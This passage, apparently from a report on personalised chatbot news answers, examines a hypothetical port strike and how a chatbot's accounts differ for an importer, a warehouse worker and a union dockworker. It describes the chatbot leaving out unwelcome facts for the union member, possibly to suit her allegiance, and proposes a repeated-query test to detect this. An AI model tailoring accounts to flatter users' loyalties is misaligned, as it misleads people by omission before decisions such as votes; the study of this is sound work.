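The importer asks only whether he can expect his deliveries this week. The chatbot replies that work resumed on Thursday, that a mediator will hear the dispute over night crews, and that another stoppage is possible if the talks fail. The reply leaves out the injury and the arrests, but he didn't ask for an account of the strike. If he then asks who was to blame, the chatbot should give him both the union's argument about safety and the company's argument about costs.

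The warehouse worker asks the chatbot what happened and gets the account from the start of this report, which includes the crew cuts, the union's warning and the striker's broken leg but leaves out the pay offer, the arrests and the managers' reasons. She didn't ask for the union's side and doesn't know that anything is missing. Her job doesn't explain these omissions, since she doesn't work at the port. A single account can't prove that her union membership caused them, but they would mislead her whatever the cause, which makes this the clearest case for changing what the chatbot writes.

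The dockworker is harder. She belongs to the union, works nights at Port Ellery and will soon have to vote on the mediator's proposal. The chatbot has her job and her union membership in its memory. She asks what happened in the strike and reads:

> Dockworkers at Port Ellery returned to work on Thursday after a three-day strike over a plan to cut night crews from eight workers to six. Union leaders say the smaller crews would make night work dangerous. A mediator will now hear the dispute.

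The size of night crews affects her more directly than anything else in the record, and it is also central to her union's case. A chatbot could therefore have produced this account by selecting only for what was relevant to her or only for what would please her.

An account tailored to her needs would probably include relevant facts even if they were unwelcome. The managers' warning about cheaper rivals bears on whether she will keep her job, and the rejected pay rise bears on what the union might still win. The chatbot left out both, which suggests that it tailored the account to her allegiance rather than her needs, although it may have omitted them only for brevity.

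Comparing her with her colleagues would give better evidence. The other 400 dockworkers did not join the strike, and some of them presumably work nights too. Researchers could ask the chatbot the same question 20 times with a memory of a night worker who joined the strike, and 20 times with a memory of one who opposed it. If the chatbot mentioned the rivals and the pay offer much more often to the opponent than to the striker, allegiance would be the likely cause.

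The dockworker needs the two missing facts before she votes, whichever explanation is right. The chatbot could add that managers expect to lose traffic to cheaper rivals unless costs fall, and that the union turned down a 4% pay rise the week before the strike. It could still begin with the night crews, because she works on one.
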